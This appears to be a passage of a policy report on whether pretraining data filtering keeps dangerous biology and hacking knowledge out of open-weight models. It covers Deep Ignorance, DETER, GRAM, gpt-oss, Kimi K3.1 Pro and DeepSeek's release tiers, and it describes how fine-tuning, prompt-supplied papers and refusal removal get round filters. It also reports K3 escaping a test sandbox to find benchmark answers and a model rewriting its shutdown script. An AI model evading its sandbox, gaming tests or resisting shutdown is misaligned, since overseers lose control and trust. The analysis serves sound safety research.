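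That comparison probably overstates the obstacle for this attack. The $200,000 also paid for test questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and the training texts were papers from PubMed, a public database of biomedical research. Collecting published papers is much cheaper than writing exams. The data argument is stronger for practical knowledge that nobody has published, but a model trained on public text is unlikely to have much of that, with or without a filter.

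### When the prompt supplies the knowledge

Even if a subject was filtered out of a model's training data, a user can paste in a paper on it, and the model can use its general abilities to interpret the paper and answer questions about it.

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models and an unfiltered one with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The closed-book version included only the question, while the open-book version also included the abstract, which contained the answer. All the models did well on the open-book version. A model with a search tool can find such abstracts, so an attacker may not need to know which paper to look for.

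Adding circuit breakers made the filtered models much more resistant to attack. The combined models largely failed the open-book questions even when the prompt contained the answer, and they also resisted attacks on their activations and prompts containing worked examples. The two defences complement each other because filtering limits the knowledge a model gains in training and circuit breakers disrupt its use of information in the prompt. However, none of the models the team tested withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model first and then gave it the papers.

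The team also tried teaching a filtered model falsehoods. They had Anthropic's Claude rewrite the biothreat papers in two versions, one with subtle errors and one with so many that it was close to nonsense, and mixed the rewritten papers into mid-training. This did little to slow later attacks and often raised the model's scores on the biothreat questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the fake papers taught the model enough of the field's vocabulary to guess better.

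One argument made in 2025 for worrying less about filtered models with search tools was that a person could find the same pages without the model, so the model adds little uplift. This holds only if the model just repeats what the pages contain. A model adds more if it can explain the pages, combine them and apply them to the user's own problem, and models became much better at all of that over the following year.

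### Anthropic's experiments

Two weeks after OpenAI released gpt-oss, Anthropic published its own filtering results in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic's models are closed, and it did this work to meet its commitments on CBRN weapons, not to prepare for an open release.

They compared six ways of recognising harmful documents. The most accurate was giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a written description of what to flag, but running such a large model over an entire pretraining corpus would have cost too much. A far smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94 against Sonnet's 0.96 on a measure that combines missed documents and false alarms. The team used the smaller model to scan the whole corpus.

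It then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on the same number of unfiltered documents. At the chosen setting, the filter lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly.

It is hard to judge a filter before training a model with it, as one result shows. Chen and colleagues also tried having Claude 3.5 Sonnet double-check the documents that the small model had flagged. Sonnet had been the best classifier in the earlier comparison, yet the models trained with this two-step filter had slightly more knowledge of CBRN weapons than those trained with no filter. This is probably because the comparison used AI-written documents, which differ from real web pages.

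These experiments, by a team using different methods and data, usefully confirm that filtering can reduce dangerous knowledge with little loss of other capabilities. They don't show whether filtering withstands tampering, because Chen and colleagues left fine-tuning the filtered models on harmful text for future work. Their unfiltered model also had very little knowledge of the subject, so there was not much to remove.

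Anthropic later decided that filtering should not be its main defence against chemical and biological misuse of its models. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards there, said that removing only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had a fairly small effect. Removing enough to matter would probably have removed a very broad range of biology and chemistry and made the models much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models did more of their own research with tools.

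O'Brien replied that the explanation left out a lot, including how thorough the filter was and whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on similar subjects. He also said that a company with a hosted model can choose between filtering and other safeguards. Anthropic prefers classifiers that screen conversations, but anyone who downloads a model can run it without them.

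### Larger models and other subjects in 2026

Several teams have since tested filtering on models of different sizes, and their results are the best available evidence on whether it will work for large ones. Most teams filtered out a harmless subject as a stand-in, because small models learn too little about real weapons for researchers to measure how much of that knowledge filtering removes.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters while keeping their knowledge of biology. They compared removing whole documents from the training data with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them (token filtering). Document filtering made the largest model as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. With token filtering,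 the equivalent was less than 1/7,000 of the computation. Both methods worked better on larger models, and token filtering did less damage to knowledge of biology for the same loss of medical knowledge.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As size increased, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on everything else. This makes sense because a larger model learns more from the dangerous documents, so filtering them out makes a bigger difference.

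The results on fine-tuning are less encouraging. In Rathi and Radford's tests, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to undo token filtering as to undo RMU, but only 1.5 times as many to undo document filtering, the kind O'Brien and colleagues used. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also removed medical documents from the training data of a model with about 1 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, made that model as good as an unfiltered one at predicting medical text.

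That is about 3,000 times less text than the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood. The teams measured different things, which probably explains much of the gap. A model can learn the style and vocabulary of medical papers from a few examples, which makes it much better at predicting the next word. But to answer a question about a particular mutation in a particular virus, it must have learned that specific fact. Question answering is the more relevant measure for misuse, but nobody has yet used both measures on the same large model.

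Maiwald and colleagues tested data filtering on protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a virus. Developers usually publish the weights, and some already leave viruses out of the training data as a precaution. The team, several of whom work at AISI, trained models of up to 3 billion parameters both with and without viral proteins in the training data.

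Before any attack, filtering worked as intended. From the smallest model size to the largest, the filtered models improved only about a third as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting mutations in viral proteins, but just as much on other proteins. The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the excluded proteins. This restored the largest model's general performance on viral sequences for $47 to $79 of computing.

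The cost of recovery grew roughly in proportion to model size between 650 million and 3 billion parameters. Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but if the trend continued, undoing the filter on a model 100 times larger would still cost less than $10,000. These figures are a rough guide at best for language models, which learn from very different data.

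### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi designed DETER to make filtering last longer. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, the method takes one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical documents, which makes the model worse at predicting that text. The filter keeps most of the subject out of the training data, and these steps counteract what the model learns from the remaining documents.

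At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens to undo this, about 20 times as many as for filtering alone. The advantage grew with model size, from three times as many tokens at 113 million parameters. The model's performance on ordinary text barely changed, though its answers to biology questions got somewhat worse. Applying RMU to the filtered model after pretraining instead raised the number of tokens needed by only about half compared with filtering alone.

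DETER supports the idea that safeguards last longer when developers build them in during pretraining. But the protection is still tiny in absolute terms, because a single H100 chip can process 2 million tokens with a model of that size in less than a minute. The method would have to keep improving with scale for a long time before it hindered a determined attacker.

### How much useful biology has to go

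Much of the knowledge that could help someone make a weapon also helps people develop vaccines. O'Brien and colleagues saw almost no loss on general tests, and they think better classifiers can fix their filter's false alarms. But those tests go up to about college level. A virologist is likely to notice gaps that MMLU doesn't measure, and the *Deep Ignorance* models weren't good enough to be useful to virologists in the first place.

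Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents removes less harmless text. An article on farming that mentions a pathogen in one sentence can stay in the training data without that sentence. Rathi and Radford also found that token filtering left the model easier to control. They trained their filtered models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The token-filtered model refused health questions twice as often as an unfiltered model and rarely refused others. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones.

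Roland and colleagues propose keeping the knowledge but storing it separately. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer of the network for each sensitive subject, such as virology or nuclear physics. During training, text on a subject mainly changes that subject's module. The developer can delete the virology module before publishing the weights and keep a complete copy for approved scientists. In tests with about half a million tokens of fine-tuning, a model with a subject's module deleted resisted relearning that subject about as well as a model trained on filtered data. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with substantially more data could partly recover the subject in either model.

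### Working out what the filter removed

A capable model might reconstruct dangerous knowledge from the harmless science it learned, as people originally did. Casper and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems of open-weight safety. They note that language models can infer facts that no single training document states, and that no theory predicts which abilities a model will gain from a given dataset. They also say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some basic French from scattered phrases in English web pages.

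O'Brien and colleagues answer that scientific knowledge of this kind is too precise to arise from unrelated documents. Maiwald and colleagues' results partly support this claim. When Maiwald's team removed data on only some families of viruses from training, their models did worse on those families and about as well as before on most others, which suggests that the models needed examples from a family to learn about it.

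But in the same study, Maiwald and colleagues found that a filtered model could recover some of its lost ability without any of the missing data. They fine-tuned it on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins only, and its predictions for viral proteins improved enough to close 63 per cent of the original gap with the unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral tests, it closed 33 per cent of the gap. Filtering out data on a subject can therefore leave a model able to infer part of it from related subjects.

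None of these models could reason through a hard scientific problem, so the tests don't show whether a much stronger model could reconstruct a dangerous method that was filtered out of its training data. This objection is most serious for the strongest models, which developers will most want to filter. It is also hard to fix with a better filter, because the general skills that would let a model reconstruct the method also make it useful for research.

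### O'Brien's change of mind

By autumn 2026, O'Brien was much less optimistic about filtering. Earlier that year, he had called it an understudied method that might become an important part of AI safety. He now wrote that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, and he feared that *Deep Ignorance* had made it look better than it was.

He did not withdraw any of the results, and he still thinks filtering prevents a model from learning a subject in pretraining. The paper had also reported the two weaknesses that now worry him most, further fine-tuning and information in the prompt. He regrets that it did not emphasize more how an attacker could get around the filter.

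O'Brien rejected one argument from the paper, that a model with a search tool adds little because people can search for themselves. He said he had been thinking too much about the chatbots of mid-2025. He can write code himself, but AI agents that run his experiments around the clock still help him a great deal. By the same reasoning, someone who can already find the right papers may still gain a lot from a model that can apply them.

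He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models improve. He therefore urged open-weight developers to put significant money into tamper-resistant methods immediately. In his view, they had barely begun to invest even in filtering. He wants a model that would neither learn a forbidden subject through fine-tuning nor reason about it from a document in the prompt. He considers building such a model an unsolved scientific problem that developers can't solve just by scaling up current methods.

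## Does filtering work in released models, and for hacking as well as biology?

OpenAI and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, have filtered the training data of open-weight models far larger than the ones in those experiments. OpenAI removed material on CBRN weapons from the pretraining data of gpt-oss. Moonshot removed material on hacking from the later training of Kimi K3.1 Pro and published a comparison with an unfiltered build.

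### The filter OpenAI reused for gpt-oss

OpenAI trained gpt-oss on trillions of tokens of text, focusing on science, mathematics, coding and general knowledge. It screened the text for harmful content, especially on biosecurity, by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o, a hosted model from 2024. The gpt-oss model card gives no details of how the filters identify harmful documents, how many they removed, or whether OpenAI replaced them with harmless scientific text.

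The filter mattered more in gpt-oss than in GPT-4o because people can download gpt-oss and strip out its refusals. After that, the gap the filter left in the model's knowledge is the only OpenAI safeguard that still has any effect.

The gpt-oss model card reports no comparison with a version trained on unfiltered data, so it is unclear how much the filter achieved. The model evidently learned a lot of biology despite the filter. After OpenAI removed its refusals, it seemed able to bring together information on all five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. Comparing gpt-oss with other open models doesn't isolate the filter's effect, because they also differ in size, data and training.

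Wallace and colleagues did not train a copy of gpt-oss on the documents the filter removed. Doing so would also have shown how much difference the filter made. OpenAI could presumably have recovered the documents by running the filter again.

The gpt-oss model card describes no equivalent filter for hacking. Not having one probably made little difference in August 2025, when general mistakes limited the models more than a lack of security knowledge did.

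### How Moonshot filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The model is Kimi K3 with further training. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 24 times as many as gpt-oss-120b. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes a much larger run of reinforcement learning than K3 had received, covering hundreds of subjects at once.

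As this training grew, Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. According to Maier's (2026) summary in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot traced the ability to security-related content scattered through its general mid-training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Maier says that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose and that the ability was a by-product of broad coding data. This description is generous to Moonshot, since the training included security tasks, but those tasks turned out to explain only a small part of the improvement.

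For the open release, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It didn't repeat K3's original pretraining, so the released model still contained whatever K3 had learned about security there. This filtering takes much less compute than the kind O'Brien and colleagues tested, because the developer doesn't have to train a new model from scratch.

Moonshot then compared the filtered and unfiltered builds on an in-house test of exploit development. The test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, with the software's built-in defences switched on. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It has three attempts at each task and succeeds if it makes the program run code that the model chose.

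*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's figures for K3 and for V4.1-Flash, a rival open model from DeepSeek. The last column converts the scores into whole tasks, assuming the test has 21 tasks.

| Model | Tasks solved | Out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, unfiltered build | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
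| K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

Without the filter, K3.1 Pro would have gained 57.2 percentage points over K3. The filter reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth, and the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3.

Even a sixth may overstate what Moonshot has shown. To the first decimal place, all four scores match a whole number of tasks out of 21, which suggests that the test has 21 tasks or a multiple of that. If it has 21, the filtered build failed two more tasks than the unfiltered one. That gap could easily be luck, and it could still be luck if the test has 42 tasks. The improvement over K3, ten tasks out of 21, is much harder to put down to luck. Moonshot's low figure for K3 is plausible, because K3 had an overall score of 32.2 per cent on a separate government test of exploit development, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack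 ability, study shows* (2026). NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers that test.

The filter may have had more effect than the scores suggest. The unfiltered model scored close to the maximum, which left little room to measure a difference between two strong models. With filtering, the share of unsolved tasks doubled from 9.5 to 19 per cent, and the gap might be wider on harder targets.

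An attacker could make up some of the difference by trying again. If attempts were independent and all tasks were equally hard, the released model would need four or five attempts per task to match the unfiltered build's results with three. In practice it would probably need more, because repeated attempts tend to fail on the same tasks, as they did with gpt-oss.

### Why most of the hacking ability survived

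K3 and K3.1 Pro share the same base, so pretraining alone wasn't enough for a high score on this test. Most of the increase came from later training, from which Moonshot had already removed the security material it could identify.

The most likely explanation is that practice at ordinary programming also makes a model better at hacking. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how an input travels through it, write a program, run it, study the error and revise. A programmer fixing a crash does nearly the same things. Training a model to do this for hours without losing track improves both hacking and debugging, and a developer that wants to sell a coding assistant can't leave that training out.

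The filter may also have missed relevant material, because lessons about security appear throughout normal software work. For example, a programmer might add a missing length check or write a test that feeds a program malformed data. A stricter filter could remove more of this material, but it would also remove examples of careful programming.

Moonshot's results don't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the filter seems to have done little damage to ordinary coding ability. The released model scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of realistic work at a computer's command line, compared with 66.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The unfiltered build's score on the same test would show how much the filter affected performance.

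### Moonshot's case for the release

Moonshot said it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Maier adds that the company says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This commitment limits an open model's hacking ability only relative to other models, so a model that solves 81 per cent of these tasks can satisfy it as long as closed models do better.

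Moonshot also argued that open models help defenders. Many organisations run old software that rarely gets a security review, and they could use a downloaded model to inspect it. The company thinks such abilities should spread gradually, which gives defenders time to prepare. This is a reasonable argument for releasing a model that is good at finding flaws. It is less persuasive for releasing one that can turn a known flaw into a working attack, which is mostly what the in-house test measures.

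Moonshot had other reasons to show restraint, although the published accounts don't connect them to the filter. K3 drew scrutiny in August, when it escaped from an isolated test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. In the week before the announcement, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting tools that use AI to discover vulnerabilities.

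### Whether an attacker could put the ability back

Moonshot doesn't say in its announcement whether fine-tuning restores the lost ability. It compared the two builds only as it had trained them. The safety research organisation FAR.AI tested the released model within days. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026), Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine report that the model refuses almost all direct requests for help with attacks, but that these refusals are easy to get around. They tested the model's willingness to help, so their result doesn't show whether the filter would withstand further training.

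K3.1 Pro's size gives it some protection that smaller models lack. OpenAI stores most of gpt-oss at 4.25 bits per parameter, so the larger version fits on one 80-gigabyte chip. At the same compression, K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion parameters would take about 1.5 terabytes, or at least 19 such chips, and training needs more memory than running the model. That rules out most hobbyists, but a criminal group could rent the 19 chips for about $40 an hour, at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier for gpt-oss.

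Training material is unlikely to be a serious obstacle either. Capture-the-flag challenges and write-ups of old vulnerabilities are public, and a computer can check automatically whether an exploit works, which makes hacking well suited to reinforcement learning. But if the filter removed only 9.5 points, an attacker may not bother to undo it, because the gain would be small and the money might be better spent on more attempts or better tools.

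### Particular facts and general skill

Whether filtering can work for a subject depends largely on whether the dangerous abilities rely on particular facts or on general skill. A model trained without the documents that contain particular facts, such as the conditions under which a certain organism grows, can't easily infer them. But models learn general skills, such as planning or debugging, from thousands of harmless sources, so a developer couldn't filter out those skills without making the model worse overall.

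In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026), the AI company Thinking Machines, which had recently released the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, criticised the common assumption that dangerous abilities appear without specific training and rise together with general intelligence. It hypothesised that a meaningful share of the knowledge in biology consists of specific findings, including protocols, reagents and experimental results. On this view, a model gets these findings from particular documents rather than by reasoning, so a developer could potentially leave them out of the training data without disturbing ordinary use. The company cites results from O'Brien and colleagues and from Anthropic as early support for this hypothesis.

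The gpt-oss models offer some indirect evidence that a model can reason very well without knowing many facts, which is roughly what developers who filter biology data hope for. On a 2025 mathematics competition, with tools, the smaller model scored 98.7 per cent and the larger one 97.9. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions answered without the web, the smaller model got 6.7 per cent right and the larger one 16.8. OpenAI attributes weak results of this kind to smaller models having less knowledge of the world.

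OpenAI also notes that browsing tends to reduce such errors. Filtering is therefore most useful when the facts missing from the model are also hard to find.

Thinking Machines doubts that filtering will work well, because a capable model may be able to work out what was removed through general reasoning, and because dangerous technical knowledge may be too hard to separate from ordinary technical knowledge. The first doubt has some experimental support, since Maiwald and colleagues' protein models recovered part of their ability on viruses from data on other proteins. The company calls the matter an open research question, and it relied on safety tests, including tests of fine-tuned copies, when it decided to release Inkling.

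Biology also involves more skill than the hypothesis suggests. The fully retrained gpt-oss did worst at working out why an experiment had failed. That task requires unwritten practical knowledge, which a filter doesn't affect, and careful reasoning about causes, which developers are trying hard to improve for other purposes. As models get better at this reasoning, they may need fewer of the withheld facts.

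Still, missing facts are a bigger obstacle in biology than in hacking. A model that lacks information about how a program handles an unusual input can get it in seconds by running the program, and can cheaply repeat this hundreds of times. Someone who lacks a detail of a laboratory procedure may need weeks, materials and laboratory skill for each try. This is one reason to expect filtering to stay effective longer for biology, even if models become equally good at reasoning in both fields.

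Hacking involves specialised knowledge, such as how to defeat particular defences, and some of its skills may be separable from ordinary programming. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, Thinking Machines suggests that sorting reports of flaws, detecting intrusions and hardening systems may help defenders most, while exploitation and evasion may favour attackers. The company proposes fine-tuning a model on defensive skills and measuring how much each side gains. It also warns that any gap might come only from suppressing the model's offensive skills, and would then disappear when an attacker worked to overcome the suppression.

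Moonshot's result is discouraging for filtering as a safeguard against hacking. The in-house test gives the model a hint and asks for a working exploit, so it focuses on the part of hacking most useful to attackers. If that part depended mainly on specialised training material, removing the material should have lowered the score by far more than 9.5 points. One test of one model isn't enough to rule out filtering for hacking, but it suggests that writing exploits depends more on general skill.

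### An experiment that could settle it

A good experiment would compare large models that differ only in whether the developer filtered their training data. For gpt-oss there is no unfiltered twin, and for K3.1 Pro there is no published test after fine-tuning. A fuller version could go as follows:

1. The developer trains a filtered and an unfiltered model of the same size for each subject, one pair for biology and one for hacking. It replaces the removed documents with harmless ones from neighbouring fields, so that both models in a pair train on the same amount of text.
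2. It removes the refusals from every model, so that nobody mistakes a refusal for ignorance.
3. As in the test suggested for tamper-resistant training, an independent team fine-tunes copies of each model for harm on equal budgets, from $100 to $1 million.
4. The team tests every copy with and without search tools, on long practical tasks as well as on questions of fact.

If the filtered biology model stayed well behind its unfiltered twin after $1 million of fine-tuning and with full use of search, that would be strong evidence that withholding facts creates a real barrier. If search alone closed the gap, the filter would protect only against the few people who can't connect the model to the internet. If search made little difference but $100 of fine-tuning closed the gap, the filter would mainly prevent accidents. For hacking, Moonshot's figures suggest that the two models would start with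 similar abilities, and the experiment would show whether that holds on harder tasks.

The team could also test the doubt about reasoning more directly by fine-tuning the filtered model only on documents that the filter had let through. Any dangerous ability it gained would have to come from inference, general skill or mistakes by the filter. In its grant announcement, Thinking Machines asks what a model can still learn from such data. It also asks whether a model that has learned planning, tool use and a subject separately could combine them into something dangerous that no example had shown it.

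The tests would have to be much larger than Moonshot's appears to be. Reliably detecting a fall from 90 to 81 per cent takes about 200 tasks for each model, or fewer if the team compares the two models task by task. The hacking tasks should also use flaws disclosed after the models finished training, so that neither model could have memorised the answers.

The experiment requires training a large model twice, and at the size of gpt-oss-120b, the second model would add about $4 million in computing costs. Thinking Machines offers up to $50,000 in credits for its fine-tuning service, which is less than the cost of a single training run in *Deep Ignorance*, so an academic team could pay for the later steps but not the initial training. A developer preparing a release already has one of the two models. Moonshot trained both filtered and unfiltered builds of K3.1 Pro, so it could run most of the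 hacking half of the experiment now without publishing the unfiltered weights.

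## Is it enough that a new model is no more dangerous than those already public?

OpenAI thought it could safely publish gpt-oss because the retrained model stayed below the High threshold and other open models already nearly matched its abilities in biology. The second reason is an argument from marginal risk. If people can already download an equally dangerous model, an attacker who can't get the new one will use the old one, so withholding the new one protects nobody.

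The argument appeals to developers partly because it requires less evidence than a fixed limit. A developer may not know what score on a biology test would make a model too dangerous to publish, but it can still remove its model's refusals and compare the model's scores with those of rival models on the same tests. Since gpt-oss, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek have relied on such comparisons.

### Choosing what to compare with

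Kapoor and colleagues' *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposes a method for making the comparison. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, lists its six steps:

1. Specify the threat, including who would do what with the model.
2. Estimate how large that risk already is without open models.
3. Examine the defences that already exist.
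4. Present evidence of how much risk the new weights would add.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The third step can change the answer considerably. Email filters that catch targeted phishing do so whether a person or a model wrote the message, so a model that writes fluent phishing emails may add less risk than it seems to. Existing defences did much less against people who fine-tuned image models to make sexual images of real individuals, and Kapoor and colleagues count this as a new risk. When they applied their method to earlier studies of open models, they often found the evidence lacking.

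The result also depends on what the open release is compared with. Kapoor and colleagues note that the baseline can be the present situation or a hypothetical one, such as offering the same model only as a hosted service. They warn against assuming that the hosted version would be safe, since its defences may be poor too.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how much the baseline matters. Moonshot put the model online on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In between, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the model's hacking ability. Their main test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, according to NIST. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking as of June, reached step 11, and the best US models reached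 step 28.5.

K3 added nothing new compared with the closed US models, but it got six steps further than GLM-5.2 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Results were similar in a test of exploit development. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24, but K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, which the best models did on about 20 of 41 tasks.

The closed models' results are also a misleading baseline for what an attacker can already do. The institutes switched off those models' system-level safeguards to measure their full capabilities, but the public gets them with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. An attacker could therefore choose between K3, which would cooperate, and stronger models that might refuse and whose providers might notice. A marginal-risk argument depends on how far an attacker could get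 with the closed models with the safeguards on, which the results don't show.

The institutes called their assessment preliminary. They could run only some tests because of how K3 was hosted. Their simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. They concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gave it initial access.

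### How Thinking Machines decided to release Inkling

Inkling and Inkling-Small were not among the most capable models when Thinking Machines released them in 2026, so the company mainly asked whether their weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It assessed this in three ways.

It first ran its own tests. Some covered CBRN weapons and hacking, including whether the models could apply their knowledge in realistic settings. Others covered ordinary harmful requests and misuse of tools. A third set paired harmful prompts with similar harmless ones in text, images and audio, across 17 languages. Both models performed similarly to other open-weight models.

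Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users on subjects such as suicide and eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in CBRN and hacking. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model recognised when it was being tested. None found abilities that would meaningfully raise real-world risk above what existing open models allowed. Where safeguards were the relevant question, none found them meaningfully weaker than those of other open models. The finding on safeguards only weakly supports release, because other open models' safeguards are easy to remove.

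Finally, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and reran the CBRN and hacking tests. These versions gave no new uplift and stayed comparable to existing open models. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

This test is less demanding than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes training the models to comply, but not training them further in biology or hacking. The omission may not matter much, because removing refusals and adding web browsing produced most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology. But that was one model, and another might gain more from specialised training. Thinking Machines also gives no scores in its account of the decision, so readers can't tell how close "comparable" was.

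In another respect, Thinking Machines was more careful than a comparison of scores requires. It wrote that not advancing the frontier of dangerous ability was "important but not sufficient", and it considered whether Inkling would make existing abilities easier to use. Two models can score the same on a hacking test even if one needs 19 data-centre chips and the other runs on a desktop computer. The desktop model adds a lot of risk because many more people can run it, but comparing scores would not show this.

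### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek made the comparison a standing rule. On 3 December 2026, it published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI. DeepSeek assesses hosted services and open weights separately, so approval for one doesn't cover the other. It places each model in one of three tiers, which Yicai Global describes in *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

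| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | An analysis of how close the model comes to DeepSeek's red lines, strict mitigations, and approval from its ethics committee |
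| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis that documents a sufficient safety margin |

A model gets a separate tier in each risk area, regardless of its overall ranking. This is sensible, because a model can be mediocre in general and still lead in biology. Judging by the institutes' results, K3 would have been L2 for hacking in July 2026.

For L2 models, DeepSeek also has to consider a staged release and prioritize mitigations that keep working after the weights are public, according to 程's report for the technology outlet Zhidongxi, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026). If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Moonshot's experience with K3.1 Pro suggests that hacking abilities will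 be difficult to remove.

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members from teams including management, safety, legal and product, and can invite outside experts. DeepSeek also keeps the staff who evaluate a model independent of those who manage its release, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek tests the model with the hosted service's safety filters switched off (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*; 刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). A recent Concordia AI evaluation of a DeepSeek model suggests that this test is worthwhile. According to ChinaTechNews, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 per cent of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12 per cent of the time with them.

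However, none of these accounts mentions a requirement for adversarial fine-tuning, which would retrain the model for harm rather than only switch off its filters. Testing without the filters shows how the weights behave as downloaded, including any refusals the model learned in training, which an attacker will also remove. If DeepSeek does no more than this, a model could be placed in L1 because it declined the hardest questions, when a retrained copy would belong in L2 or L3. DeepSeek does assess what a model can do separately from what it tends to do, so its testers may have other ways of getting past refusals.

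DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek doesn't commit to publishing its full safety-margin analyses. Outsiders will therefore have as much trouble checking an L3 decision as METR had checking OpenAI's High threshold. 刘 also questions whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

### How small increases add up

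The tiers are strictest for models that match the most capable closed models. The relative part of the policy matters most in the lower tiers, where a model that falls just short of the strongest open one needs neither committee approval nor a red-line analysis. Relying on comparisons alone can go wrong, as a simple example shows.

As in the earlier example of uplift, suppose that 20 out of 100 untrained people can work out a hazardous procedure with a search engine, and that society could tolerate at most 30 succeeding. Every developer follows the same relative rule, which allows it to publish a model if at most two more people succeed with it than with the best model already public. Each new model raises the number who succeed by the full two.

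| Release | People who succeed | Added by this release | Relative rule (at most 2 more) | Fixed limit (at most 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 22 | 2 | Passes | Passes |
| 5th | 30 | 2 | Passes | Passes |
| 6th | 32 | 2 | Passes | Fails |
| 20th | 60 | 2 | Passes | Fails |
| 40th | 100 | 2 | Passes | Fails |

By the 40th release everyone succeeds, although no developer has broken the rule. Ten developers each publishing two such models a year would reach the 40th release in two years, and would pass the fixed limit within four months. A higher limit would only delay this. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the problem a "boiling frog" scenario, and says companies or regulators need a stable threshold for tolerable risk before they can use marginal risk safely.

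The relative rule could be tightened to allow no increase in danger at all. If every developer followed it perfectly, open models would never become more dangerous than they are now, but imprecise tests would make it hard to follow. On a test with 100 pass-or-fail questions, two models that score around 50 per cent have to differ by about 14 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A developer that treats "no significant difference" as "no more dangerous" could let through a large increase, and the next developer would then compare its model with that more dangerous one.

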